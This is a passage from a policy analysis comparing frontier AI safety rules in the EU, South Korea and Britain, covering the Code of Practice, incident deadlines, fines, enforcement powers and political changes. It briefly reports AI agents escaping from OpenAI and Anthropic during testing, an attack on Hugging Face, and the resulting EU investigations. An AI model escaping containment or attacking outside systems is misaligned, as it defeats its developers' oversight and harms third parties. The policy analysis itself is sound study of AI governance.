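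| Report on each model | Public, with summaries of risk assessments | Sent to the AI Office, with a detailed case that the risks are acceptable; usually updated every six months for the most capable models |
| Outside evaluators | Describe the company's approach | Use them, or justify not doing so |
| Release | Describe how risk assessments inform the decision | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
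| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The European review is more demanding than California's. The company must assess whether its plan suits the models it expects to build over the next 12 months, and record any time it failed to follow the plan and why. California's SB 53 requires a review but doesn't specify what the company must look for.

A model report must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. The samples let officials check, for example, whether a model failed a biology question because it lacked the knowledge or because the testers asked the question badly.

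The public gets less, because a European signatory may publish only a summary of its plan, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate risk. Outsiders who want to read a full plan may depend more on California's law than on Europe's. Zhu notes that neither system requires a company to identify each changed commitment, though a changelog that explains "how" a plan changed comes closer than a general justification.

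A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold.

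### Acceptable risk under the Code

The Code goes beyond process in its rules on when a company may proceed. A signatory must take these steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Define measurable tiers for each of these risks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
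3. Explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works.
4. Add a safety margin for error, for example because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, or because users may find a way round the safeguards.
5. Develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must take steps such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then assess it again.

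The last step resembles the release bans that California and New York dropped. It is weaker in that the company itself sets the level of acceptable risk. But the company must justify that level to a regulator that can challenge it, and no official in the three American states has an equivalent role.

The weak plan described earlier, with its single high threshold for biological weapons, would probably fail under the Code. It has no tier for manipulation and no safety margin, and the company would have to explain why helping people with some scientific training is an acceptable risk. The AI Office would still find it hard to reject a lenient tier that every developer used. The Code requires "appropriate" measures, defined partly by best practice, and best practice means whatever providers of the models it covers accept as best, so that part of the standard is lax if the whole industry is.

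Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating a tolerance openly. Without a stated tolerance, a company sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which outsiders can't easily examine. A stated tolerance also makes later weakening visible. So far the Code has done little to make such weakening visible to the public. It calls for a high-level description of the safeguards that each tier triggers, but OpenAI's published compliance document lacks one. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version.

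### Who signed

The Commission announced 26 signatories on August 1, 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Six of the eight developers most likely to fall under SB 53 have therefore accepted the Code's safety rules. Of the other two, Nvidia is not on the list, and Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

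Meta must obey the Act whether or not it signs the Code. Signing mainly changes how the European Commission checks a company. In its invitation to providers, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which gives them more predictability. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

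### European enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which member states and the Commission share enforcement of the Act as a whole. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models.

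The European Commission can now demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it. It can also request that a provider add safeguards, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it, according to the Commission's official copy of *Article 93*. It can request safeguards only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints against the model's provider through a channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

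A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or doesn't comply with a request, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

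Such a fine could deter a company from skipping a test. Under the assumptions used earlier, skipping one would save this company a week's delay, worth about $38.5 million. The expected fine would exceed that saving if the company put the chance of paying the full $600 million above about 6.4% ($38.5 million ÷ $600 million). The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so companies may think the chance is lower.

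The first test is likely to be the planned investigations into the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, convened the Act's panel of scientific experts on October 9, 2026, and the AI Office then sent both companies questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reported that the Commission received their answers on November 24.

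In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, because it exempts research and development before release. However, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk extends to risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

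A Commission official took a middle position in October, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would also mean that a company with poor containment broke no rule until an escape affected the market, which gives it little incentive to improve containment. Signatories of the Code have promised more, since they agreed to manage risk throughout development, but the Code can't extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts.

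### What the new Commission and the simplification package changed

Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024, and a new Commission took office that December. The handover was a modest test of durability, because Ursula von der Leyen remained the Commission's president. Drafting of the Code began before the handover and finished afterward.

The new Commission soon set out to simplify EU law. In its 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, it cited delays in appointing national authorities and a lack of technical standards for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. Parliament and the member states adopted the changes on July 8, 2026. The amendments, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers over models began.

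The package postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not amend the articles on the duties for models with systemic risk, the Commission's powers over those models, or the fines. In the terms used for American laws, the frontier duties kept both their legal force and their strictness.

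It made one change to the Code's legal position. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the package's explanatory text, this is because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. Companies can still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate, so little changes for them in practice. A future Commission may be able to withdraw its support for the Code more easily, since it would have no formal act to repeal.

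Other changes strengthened enforcement. The AI Office must receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget process. It also gained sole authority over most AI systems whose developer built the underlying model, and it can enter offices, copy records and question staff. These inspection powers cover the rules for AI systems, such as chatbots, but not the separate duties on the models inside them. They could still make the AI Office a more capable regulator of the same companies.

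The Commission's stated reasons for the delay help explain why it did not apply to the frontier duties. The rules for high-risk systems depended on unfinished standards and on national authorities that some countries had not appointed. The frontier duties needed neither, because the Code existed and the Commission enforces the duties itself. They also cover only a handful of companies, most of them American, whereas the postponed rules affect many European employers and manufacturers. Colorado's planning duties had a similarly wide reach, and they failed while the American frontier laws survived.

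### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, 12 days after it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. An acting president's government promulgated the Act in January 2025, to take effect a year later. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election on June 3. The Act took effect on schedule on January 22, 2026.

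Article 32 requires a company whose AI system exceeds a computing threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The company must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the Act does not require it to publish them. South Korea therefore requires much of the work behind a safety plan but has no full safety-plan mandate.

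The Assembly left the threshold to a presidential decree. Lee's government set it at 10²⁶ operations, the same as the American figure and ten times the European one, and added tests of how advanced and how risky the system is. A later president could raise or lower the number without a vote in the Assembly. The duty to manage risk is harder to remove because it is in the statute, but a high enough threshold would mean it applied to no developer.

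The ministry can investigate a suspected breach of Article 32 and order the company to correct it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), equal to about half a minute of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not investigate or fine companies except in serious cases, such as those involving deaths. Ordinary enforcement will therefore not begin before late January 2027.

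The change of president thus left the law in force but did not bring prompt enforcement. It is hard to blame the change for the delay, because the Assembly had chosen the low fines before Lee took office and companies had asked for more time to prepare. Lee's party held a majority in the Assembly before and after the election, so the legislators who had passed the Act had little reason to repeal it. The case therefore shows little about whether the Act would survive under a president whose party had opposed it.

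### Britain's unpassed AI bill

On May 22, 2024, the day after the Seoul commitments were announced, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called a general election. Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and won on July 4.

The new government repeated the aim that month in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, but did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding. By mid-2025 ministers were instead considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed the legislation further. No government bill on frontier AI has become law.

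Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models before release. It depends on developers' cooperation because it has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release. British officials can complain if a company drops a promise it made at the Seoul AI summit, but they can't fine it. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the binding rules on its safety planning come from California and the European Union.

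By November 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister. On November 30 Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

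A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). There is a reasonable case for this order, since most frontier developers are based abroad and a British rule that conflicted with others could lead them to delay releases in Britain. But California and the EU legislated without waiting for an international agreement. A compact would bind companies only if governments then turned it into law, a step Britain has not taken since Seoul.

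### How the three systems compare

| | European Union | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of government | New Parliament and Commission in 2024, under the same Commission president | Yoon to Lee, June 2025, with a change of party | Conservatives to Labour, July 2024; Starmer to Burnham by November 2026 |
| Legal force | Binding duties on models, with a voluntary code for the plan | Binding duty, with the threshold set by decree | None |
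| Strictness | High: measurable risk tiers, and no release unless the company finds the risks acceptable | Moderate: manage risk and report the results | Whatever each company promises |
| Enforcement | Powers since August 2026; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly suspended until at least January 2027; fines up to 30 million won | None; testing depends on consent |

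The European duties are probably the hardest of the three to repeal, because the Commission must propose the change and both the European Parliament and enough member states must accept it. South Korea's Assembly could repeal its Act with an ordinary majority if the president agreed. Britain has only promised a law, and a new prime minister could drop that promise without taking any action.

Enforcement is easier to weaken than the Act itself. The Commission decides whether to investigate, and it also handles the EU's trade relations with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported that the planned investigations could increase tensions. In response, the Commission could narrow a case, delay it or accept modest commitments without Parliament amending the Act. A foreign government can therefore put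 pressure on a mandate even when domestic politicians have left it unchanged.

Timing seems to have mattered more than which party won. The European and South Korean duties were already law when governments changed, so a new government would have had to act to remove them. In Britain, the party that wanted binding rules won, but two and a half years later it still had not passed any. The comparison can't prove that timing was the cause, because the jurisdictions also differ in their legal systems, AI industries and relations with Washington.
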